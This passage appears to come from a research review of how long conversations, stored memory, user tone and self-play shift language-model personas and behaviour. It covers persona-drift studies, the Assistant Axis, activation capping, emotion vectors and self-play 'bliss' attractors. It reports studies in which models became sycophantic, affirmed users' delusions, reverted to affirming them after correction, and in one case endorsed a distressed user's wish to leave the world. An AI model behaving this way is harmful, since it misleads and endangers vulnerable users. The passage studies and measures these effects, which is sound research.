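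The user can no longer add messages to the ended chat, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The new chat starts without the hostile history, except for anything stored in memory. According to Digital Trends' *You can argue with Claude, but don’t be a bully, says Anthropic*, the feature also worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by October 2026.

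Anthropic introduced the ability to end conversations mainly as a precaution for the welfare of its models, in case they have any. The company says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had tended to end harmful conversations when it could, and had shown what Anthropic calls a pattern of apparent distress. These observations of behaviour do not establish that the model feels anything.

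Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that the rule takes effect on 12 November 2026 and that ending conversations will remain the main way to enforce it. The policy also allows Anthropic to respond to violations in general by warning users or by limiting or suspending their access.

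Anthropic's rule against abusing Claude covers only extreme cases. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as exempting ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and research on models. The article also cites Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who argues that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to think it may be conscious, and that this will make AI harder to control.

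When Claude ends a chat after prolonged abuse, this is therefore an effect of the user's attitude, but an intended one. The boundaries that Claude Fable 5 set in 47 of its 48 final replies may also be intended, since Anthropic expects Claude to try redirecting an abusive user before ending the chat. A worse answer to a later, civil question would be harder to explain as a design choice.

Claude's habit of offering help without doing the work is harder to interpret. The two models may have been waiting for the user to calm down, as a developer might want, or they may have lost track of the task among the insults. Guey and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by adding a sixth message that politely repeats the original request. A model that was only waiting should then do the work as well as it would in a new conversation.

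## Experiments on long conversations and stored memory

A model's behaviour can also change during conversations in which nobody is hostile. Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from the persona its developer or operator intended. To measure it, researchers put the same question to a model at several points in a conversation and score each answer against the intended persona. They ask the question in a copy of the conversation, which they then discard, so one test cannot influence the next. The question and the weights stay the same, so apart from random variation, any change in the answers must come from the added conversation.

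### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, used this method on LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave two copies of the model different system prompts and had them talk for eight rounds of one message each. One system prompt was "Always reply in French." To test whether the model followed it, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with a question about what tourists should do in London, and software estimated how much of the answer was in French.

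The researchers ran 200 conversations between two copies of the model, using pairs of prompts drawn at random from a set of 100. Within eight rounds, the model followed its own prompt noticeably less and had begun to adopt the other copy's persona. It also drifted from its prompt when the other copy had no persona, so imitation cannot be the only cause.

### Characters that fade over a hundred rounds

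In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They assigned each model eight fictional characters in turn, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. In half of the dialogues, the user interviewed the character, for example about its favourite book. In the other half, the user made ordinary requests from real chats, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from start to end, and asked the model the same sets of test questions at each point.

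The models drifted from their characters in both kinds of dialogue, but faster when the user made ordinary requests. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no character. Software found 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing the two sets of answers after the full dialogue than at the start. Larger models drifted less, but still drifted.

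Fading sometimes made the models safer. When Gemma 3 played Lestat, it initially answered in character when asked how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused. It also became more likely to refuse harmless questions in the interview dialogues.

Even the longest dialogues filled less than three-quarters of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in, so the models still had access to the description of their character. The users' messages were fixed in advance, so they did not depend on the model's replies as a real person's would. The dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large public collection of real chats, although the earlier test points cover more typical lengths.

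### A default persona that shifts during coding

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the default assistant can also shift, although the results above could suggest that it is a stable state to which models return. The researchers collected 57 real sessions in which people had worked with a coding agent, mostly on software, and copied the context at several points. They then asked models to set the task aside and answer questions about themselves, such as what their favourite programming language was.

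For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled the standard assistant, without knowing which context had preceded it. The measure of drift is:

$$\text{drift gap} = \text{mean score after filler} - \text{mean score after the real session}$$

In one example, a model denied having preferences after the filler, which scored 3, but chose Python after the real session, which scored 0.

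The researchers tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns. The gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 of them. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Plain factual questions produced gaps near zero for nearly all models, so the drift was not a general decline in their answers. In the wider set of sessions, models still identified themselves as AI. They mainly became more willing to express preferences, which some developers may not mind.

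Claude had written the agent's side of the session that all 23 models received. A model from another company may therefore have been picking up Claude's style rather than drifting as it would in its own conversations. Ding and colleagues did not test all 23 models in their own conversations.

In the larger test, on all 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first test point and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had about as much effect as the original history. A model can give much the same answer about its favourite language after a stranger's coding session as after a long, friendly session with the user, so a user who credits the relationship for the answer may be mistaken.

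The measured drift depends heavily on the judge. In the larger test, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 points. Judges from five model families differed on whether the average gap was positive or negative, but all measured more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In an extension from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

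Coding software often compacts a long session, shortening the earlier context to make room for more work. This does not reliably reset the model. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, which Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change.

Assigned characters fade towards the model's default, but the default itself can also shift. *Persistent Personas?* uses the default to mean whatever the same model does without a character. In dialogues with ordinary requests, models without a character also became worse at following instructions in later rounds. Both kinds of drift may occur because a model's answers move towards the manner that the surrounding text makes likely. Requests for recipes suggest a helpful assistant, while hours of shared debugging may suggest a colleague with opinions. Lu and colleagues found that bounded tasks keep models in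 their default persona, but the coding experiment interrupted the task with a personal question.

### Reminders as a remedy

Ding and colleagues also inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens before the question. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and showed it how to answer a request with a single command. Nearly all models then scored close to the maximum again.

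This is partly unsurprising, because telling a model that it has no preferences just before asking about its favourite language gives it the answer. Restating the instructions worked equally well. On some formatting tasks, a similar exchange that did not mention the persona helped just as much. The reminder therefore seems to improve instruction-following in general rather than undo a specific change in persona.

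*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school, and judges rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms. Repeating the full description of the student reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder by 22–27%. Reminders sent only when the ratings had drifted worked no better than those sent on a fixed schedule.

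An instruction about the behaviours that had faded reduced drift by 87%, but no method eliminated it. The model that wrote these instructions had access to the ratings for the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success, so it was in effect writing instructions to improve those ratings.

These percentages probably understate what a permanent reminder could do, because Leins and colleagues kept each reminder for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, only 3 of the student's 14 replies had a reminder in their context.

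### Stored profiles and real histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversation histories to study how stored memory affects a model's replies. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions. They sent an average of 90 messages each, all in one continuous conversation.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, based on Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full history, and with a short profile that a model had extracted from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

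| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history | Change with stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. Strictly, they apply to students who were neither men nor liberals, but gender and politics made no significant difference.

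For Gemini, adding a user profile raised the estimated rate of sycophancy from 30% to about 75%, far more than adding the full history used to create the profile. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Giving models the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help to separate the two effects.

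The researchers also gave the models conversations unrelated to the student. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Some models therefore become more agreeable with almost any earlier conversation in their context. Llama's figures are less certain because the researchers excluded the cases where it produced nonsense, which happened with 38% of the students' histories and 55% of the unrelated conversations.

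Agreeing with users is different from mirroring their views. To measure mirroring, Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without each student's history. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their views. They also rated how accurately the model had guessed their politics from the history.

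Adding the history made no significant difference, on average, to how closely explanations matched students' views. But the match was closer when the model had guessed those views correctly. Scores were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the guess was very accurate than when the model made no guess. The same students rated the guesses and the explanations, so those who rated one generously may have rated the other generously too.

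A model can therefore become more agreeable without knowing anything about the user, but it seems to need such knowledge to mirror them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) draws a related distinction between emotional alignment with a user and independence of judgement, and reports that personalization's effect on independence depends on the role the model plays.

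Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots because companies do not let researchers' software access them. The researchers used profiles as a simple substitute, so ChatGPT's own memory could have a larger or smaller effect.

### The website and the programming interface

Most of the experiments described so far used an API, an interface through which software sends text directly to a model. Ordinary users go through a website or app, which may add a system prompt, filters and other features. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). They had another model, Kimi K2, play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and talk to GPT-4o and GPT-5 for 20 turns. They ran 56 conversations, one for each combination of 14 opening messages, two models and two ways of reaching them.

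On the website, research assistants copied every message by hand. Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including pushback and suggesting outside help. They also rated how strong each behaviour was.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, but the difference was smaller. Testing a chatbot through the API can therefore make it look either more or less harmful than the version people use on the website.

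On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with an August run of the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so the simulated user or the grading is unlikely to have caused the reversal. More likely, OpenAI had changed GPT-5. Its API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", suggests a version that changes over time.

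The audit is small, and the two assistants' grades for individual behaviours agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. But the main results were the same with either assistant's grades or GPT-5's. The researchers used temporary chats, so the results exclude any effect of stored memory.

Because Kimi K2 reacted to each reply, a model that encouraged it early could receive more extreme messages later. This feedback may account for part of the difference between the models.

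### The same delusional history for five models

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Luke Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by giving every model the same history. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* describes the simulated user, Lee, who starts out curious about eccentric ideas and gradually comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. The researchers tested five models at the start of a conversation, after part of the history and after all of it.

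The Insider's *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре* reports that the full history had 116 messages, after which the models answered 16 test prompts on subjects such as suicide and stopping psychiatric medication. The longer history made GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro more dangerous, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did more to steer Lee back towards reality. Long conversations therefore affect models differently, probably in large part because companies train them differently.

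### Criticism that does not last

*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tests whether models affirm delusions because they cannot see what is wrong with them. Luthra ran conversations between simulated users and three models: Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. When the claims a model had affirmed were presented to it in isolation, it criticised them correctly.

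Luthra also tried to correct models during the conversation by telling them to be honest, telling them that their replies had made the user more confident, or asking them to assess their own behaviour. Each method led the models to disagree explicitly, but they returned to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user resumed the original line.

In the coding experiment, by contrast, Ding and colleagues detected no weakening of the short reminder's effect for as long as they measured it. No user in that experiment kept pressing the model to abandon the reminder.

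Luthra's experiment was small, and he ran most of the corrections on Haiku 5.5 alone. Presenting a claim in isolation shortens the context, but it also removes the user who is invested in the claim, and the model may treat the request as a task to evaluate the claim. The result therefore shows that the models could criticise the claims, but not which part of the conversation stopped them.

### Possible causes of drift

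One proposed cause is fading attention to early instructions. When a model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and these weights add up to 1. As a conversation grows, the same total is divided among more tokens. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, Li and colleagues found that the system prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

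They tested this explanation by artificially raising the share:

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

Here π is the system prompt's original share of attention, π′ is the new share, and k sets the strength of the change. If the original share is 10% and k is 0.5, the new share is about 32%. The method made the persona more stable, but stronger settings lowered the model's scores on exam questions. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped.

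This shows that attention to the instructions affects how well a model follows them. It does not prove that fading attention caused the drift, since extra attention would probably strengthen the instructions whatever had weakened them. Fading attention also cannot explain all of the drift. Characters faded faster during ordinary requests than during interviews, even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues accounted for the number of tokens. The default assistant's character comes largely from training rather than from instructions at the start of the context, and its drift in the coding sessions appeared early and did not grow.

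Another possible cause is that models imitate their own earlier replies. Luthra favours this explanation but did not test it. It fits the slower fading in interviews, where the model's earlier replies were mostly in character, but the interview questions kept bringing up the character, which could also explain the slower fading. In the logs of the 19 harmed users, the chatbot's earlier messages had the longest-lasting statistical association with its later ones, but this does not establish causation. An experimenter could test the explanation by keeping every user message in a delusional conversation and replacing the model's affirming replies with critical ones. If the model then criticised the next claim, its own replies would have been an important part of the cause.

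Models may also adapt to what they infer about the user. Jain and colleagues' results on political views support this, though the researchers did not randomly vary how much a history revealed. Their results on agreement do not support it, because unrelated conversations also made some models more agreeable, and how well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. Luthra found no clear effect from telling a model that the user was senior, but tested only one model with a small sample. Inferences about the user would not always make a model more agreeable. Lee's full history contains much stronger signs of illness than his first messages, which may be why Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more cautious.

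## Measurements inside the model, and conversations with no human in them

The drift scores from the coding sessions depended heavily on the judge, but researchers who have a model's weights can measure drift without asking anyone to rate the replies. For every token, each layer of the neural network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the text. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correlate with a property of the text, such as fear.

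### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates a model's default persona from other characters. They used three models with public weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had each play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For every role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, and another model discarded the replies that did not express the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies, and did the same for replies in which the model answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between these averages:

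$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here h̄_assistant is the average for the default assistant, and h̄_roles is the average over the roles that the model fully took on. If v has a length of 1, a reply's position on the axis is the projection of its average activation h:

$$\text{position} = h \cdot v$$

A high position means that the model is operating much as it does when it answers as itself.

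Subtracting two averages always produces some direction, whether or not the model uses it. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the main direction along which the roles differ, leaving out the default assistant. In all three models, fantastical characters lay at one end of this direction and reviewers, analysts or consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the second group.

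The researchers also steered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple of v while they were writing. When Qwen was steered away from the assistant persona while playing an economist, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. The direction therefore influences the persona as well as indicating it.

### Which conversations moved the models

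In the main experiment on drift, Lu and colleagues replaced real users with three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which played users with various backgrounds. People checked that the transcripts read naturally. The experiment covered four subjects, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding and writing conversations, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, whichever model played the user.

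To find out what predicted these positions, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A message's embedding explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the previous position.

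The analysis doesn't fully support that conclusion. A message also reveals the subject of the conversation, so almost any message from a philosophical conversation would predict a low position, even if the earlier turns had caused the low position. Putting the same final message after different conversations would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the earlier turns, as Ding and colleagues did with their behavioural scores.

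When the researchers grouped the messages by meaning, low positions followed messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experience, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful. One message accused the model of "still hedging", much as the user on OpenAI's forum had done before ChatGPT's replies changed. High positions followed bounded tasks, technical questions, and requests for editing or practical advice.

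These groups describe what users talked about rather than how kindly they spoke. A user can warmly ask for a checklist or coldly demand an account of the model's feelings. The experiment did not vary warmth while keeping the subject the same, so it is much better evidence for an effect of subject than for an effect of warmth.

### Holding the activations in range

If drift along the axis causes the strange replies, preventing it should make them less strange. Lu and colleagues tested this with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position τ:

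$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose τ is 5. A position of 7 stays unchanged, because the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0. A position of 2 gives a minimum of −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. The researchers set τ near the default assistant's average and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall.

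They then replayed several conversations with the same user messages. In one, a user grew convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with it, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap it recognised serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

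Because the user's words were fixed, a change in the user's attitude cannot explain the improvement. But the case studies were a few chosen conversations, which the researchers had also used to check their settings for the cap. A real user might have written something else after a more cautious reply. The three models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none reasoned at length before answering, since the researchers had switched off Qwen's thinking mode.

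### How a user's emotion registers

A model's position on the Assistant Axis gives little information about how it takes in a particular message. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic examined this more directly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the corresponding stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

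The researchers then wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user complained that Claude's last response was useless and had wasted their time. The researchers compared the activations at the end of each message with those just before the reply began. The "loving" vector rose between these points for every message, including the complaint. The emotion in the reply's opening words also correlated more strongly with readings just before the reply (0.87) than with readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). Eight messages is a small sample, but the results count against the idea that Claude simply returns the user's emotion.

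The measurements are also evidence against the idea that kindness puts Claude in a lasting good mood. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and a search for a persistent emotional state found nothing convincing. Earlier text can still affect the vectors, because the model can refer back to it. In one comparison, a user described the same anniversary party after saying that the marriage had been going either well or badly. The "happy" vector was higher just before the reply when the marriage had been going well.

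Steering showed that the vectors affect what Claude writes. In one test, a user claimed to paint future events and was scared to paint disasters. Claude normally suggested coincidence and selective memory, but with the "loving" vector raised, it called the ability "a profound gift". Across a set of such tests, raising "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, and lowering them made Claude harsher. A warm user could in principle have the same effect as the steering. Testing this would require measuring how much warm messages raise the vectors' activation, then steering by only that amount.

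Post-training also changes how a model responds to warmth. When a user called Claude "basically perfect", the model's internal representation of "jubilant" was weaker, and that of "brooding" stronger, after post-training than before. The post-trained model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

Some researchers question whether the vectors represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that they may represent the situations in which people have those emotions, since the method would pick up either. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a simpler explanation. He averaged fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context, over each story and used the averages to identify 12 emotions in stories that avoided naming them. The method scored 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

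Ordinary word associations can therefore explain much of the success in reading emotions from activations. They do not easily explain another of Anthropic's tests, in which a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the activation of the "terrified" vector, although almost all the words were the same. Barenholtz also excludes the steering results from his criticism. In studying users' influence, it matters less whether the vectors represent emotions or situations than whether a user's words shift their activation enough to change the reply.

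### Frustration in the voice

A user's tone of voice can also convey attitude to a model. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested eight models that take in speech directly. They used synthetic speech to make four versions of each of 353 tasks, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice.

The frustrated voice did not detectably change the accuracy of seven of the eight models. The eighth, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, gained 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 12.2), which is too far from zero to be a chance result of testing eight models.

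Unchanged accuracy could mean that a model detects frustration and handles it, or that it doesn't detect it. When the wording was neutral, none of the eight models labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. Human listeners, who heard excerpts from some of the clips, classified the voice correctly in 65.3% of judgements. The frustration was mild, and seven of the models did recognise strong acted anger.

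Luo and colleagues inspected the activations of two models with public weights, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio, and found that both encoded the sound of frustration but retained little of it when they answered. They trained a simple classifier on the activations to pick the frustrated clip from a pair with the same words, where guessing would score 0.50. In the middle of the part that processes sound, the classifier scored 0.67 for Qwen and 0.69 for MiMo-Audio. Just before the model answered, the scores had fallen to 0.61 for Qwen and 0.54 for MiMo-Audio, which was no better than chance.

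Frustrated wording, by contrast, changed the models' accuracy by no more than 3.9 points in either direction, although they recognised it in 40% to 75% of clips. This agrees with the larger text experiments on tone. Each task had only one turn, so the tests did not measure how a model's manner would change over a long spoken conversation.

### What models do when no user is present

All these conversations had a user, even if a model or a script played the part. Self-play, in which two copies of the same model talk to each other, provides a control that user reports lack. If the copies end up in a strange state, a user's attitude cannot have caused it, although people still have some influence through the training data and the opening instructions.

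Anthropic reported the best-known result in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which describes the models' behaviour and safety tests. It ran 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns between copies of Opus 4. The conversations tended to move towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in little more than symbols and short phrases about unity. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to settle into, and says it emerged without intentional training. A spiral emoji, which also recurs among the spiral personas, appeared in 16.5% of the conversations, and 2,725 times in one of them.

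Reports of how often this happens refer to different stages of the pattern. Nautilus quotes Anthropic's figure of 90% to 100% for conversations that quickly turned to philosophical questions about consciousness and related subjects, which is only the first stage. Kyle Fish, who set up the experiments, says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations went on to something like the bliss state.

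The instructions also gave the copies complete freedom, which removed the tasks that normally keep a model in its default persona. In automated tests where Claude had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. A partner who keeps setting tasks probably makes the state less likely, although these tests also differed from self-play in other ways.

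Conversations between later versions of Claude drifted to other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common main topic in 200 conversations per model. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 7* of the same notes.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
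| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | About 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

A user who noticed their Claude talking less about consciousness after an upgrade would therefore have a good explanation unrelated to their own behaviour.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models from six companies each talk to itself. Each model had five conversations of 60 messages, starting with "Hello!" and with no task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged how far each conversation had progressed through six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1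 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

The pattern is thus not limited to Anthropic's models, and not all of them show it. Five conversations per model are too few to estimate rates precisely. The judge relied on phases that earlier writers had used to describe this kind of conversation, so it may have missed other states that the remaining models settled into.

Such states are not necessarily harmful. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek replied safely to harmful requests more often after their self-play conversations than without them. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, so the spiritual content may not have been the reason.

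### End regions that differ between models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for end states of any kind. They had models argue opposite sides of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted the replies into embeddings and subtracted each topic's average so that differences between topics would not dominate. These embeddings represent the finished text, whereas Lu and colleagues measured activations inside the model.

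In self-play, the conversations started in much the same region and then separated by model. Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score above 1 for every model, but the score cannot fall below 1. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, which works out as:

$$S = \frac{W_A + W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

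Here μ is the centre of a model's end points, and W is their average squared distance from it. Two models whose end points had the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are below 2.

Other results support the claim better. The models returned to similar regions when they repeated the debates with different random seeds, and giving both sides a neutral role did not remove the separation. The models also differed in ways a reader could notice. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an average of 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself and Qwen 3.5 an average of 0.12. Grok 4.1 agreed least with its partner.

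One explanation for these end states is that developers leave the assistant's character incomplete. Ko and Geiping describe an argument by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. Sofroniew and colleagues also note that developers cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model draws on what it has learned about people.

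Lu and colleagues found some support for this in models that had not yet gone through post-training. Steering these models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a spiritual purpose. The assistant therefore seems to inherit much of its character from helpful people in the training text, so it has little to do in a conversation where nobody needs help. But this does not explain why successive versions of Claude behave so differently in such conversations, which suggests that the details of post-training matter too.

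Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes a mechanism that Ko and Geiping summarise as the amplification of small biases. Each copy of the model returns a slightly stronger version of what it received. If every reply strengthened a tendency by 10%, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies (1.1³⁰). But amplification does not affect everything. When Ko and Geiping let models discuss the topics without assigning them sides, the models' opinions settled at different levels instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

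### What the partner changes

Self-play suggests a division of influence in which the model supplies a set of likely end states, and the partner affects which one a conversation reaches and how fast. Ko and Geiping's debates between different models provide a test. If the division is right, a model's end point should shift when its partner changes, usually towards the partner's own end region. They measured this shift as:

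$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

Here s_A and s_B are the end points of models A and B in self-play, and m_A is where A ends when it debates B. An α of 0 means A moved no closer to B's end point along the line between s_A and s_B, and an α of 1 means it moved the full length of that line. α averaged 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that Claude Haiku resists its partners' influence more than GPT-4.1 nano does. The models also ended well off the line, at a distance of about 0.8 times its length.

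Random variation could produce similar numbers without any influence. A second self-play debate would not end at exactly the same point as the first. In a 384-dimensional space like this one, three random points from the same cloud usually form a nearly equilateral triangle. The third point would then have an α of about 0.5 and lie about 0.87 of the line's length to the side. A model whose end points vary more would also appear easier to pull. To correct for this, the researchers could calculate α for a repeated self-play debate and subtract it.

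Their measure of convergence does not have this problem, because random variation alone would not bring two models closer on average. Across 17 pairs, the end points were 23.6% closer when the models debated each other than when each debated itself. The effect ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok and Gemini Flash. Some of the convergence may occur because the models are discussing the same point at the end of a debate, rather than because they have adopted each other's manner.

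But the models did pick up habits from their partners. Those paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself than they did in self-play. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners flatter more. The results from mixed pairs suggest that a partner can change where a conversation ends up, but that each model limits how far the conversation moves. They do not show that each model has a fixed set of end states, since a pair could settle into one that neither model reaches in self-play.

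A human partner may influence a model more than another model would, or less. Anthropic's tests with simulated users suggest that the user's influence depends on the model version. According to *Section 5* of the notes on Mythos Preview, that model does not mirror distressed users and, unlike Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, does not amplify negative emotion from turn to turn.

There is less evidence on speed, because none of these studies varied a partner's warmth and measured how soon the result appeared. Researchers could test this with scripted users who raise the same subjects warmly, neutrally or coldly with one frozen model, and record the turn, if any, at which each conversation reaches a state already known from self-play. If warmth mattered, the warm conversations would reach that state sooner or more often.

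## A formal model of a chatbot and a user confirming each other

The amplification proposed as a cause of self-play's end states could also strengthen a belief shared by a chatbot and a person. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this process mathematically to test a common explanation of delusional spirals, that a chatbot's constant agreement turns a suspicion into a conviction. In their model, this can happen even to a user who reasons without error from the chatbot's replies.

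### Seven confirming messages

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds, it is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p(\text{message} \mid \text{belief is true})}{p(\text{message} \mid \text{belief is false})}$$

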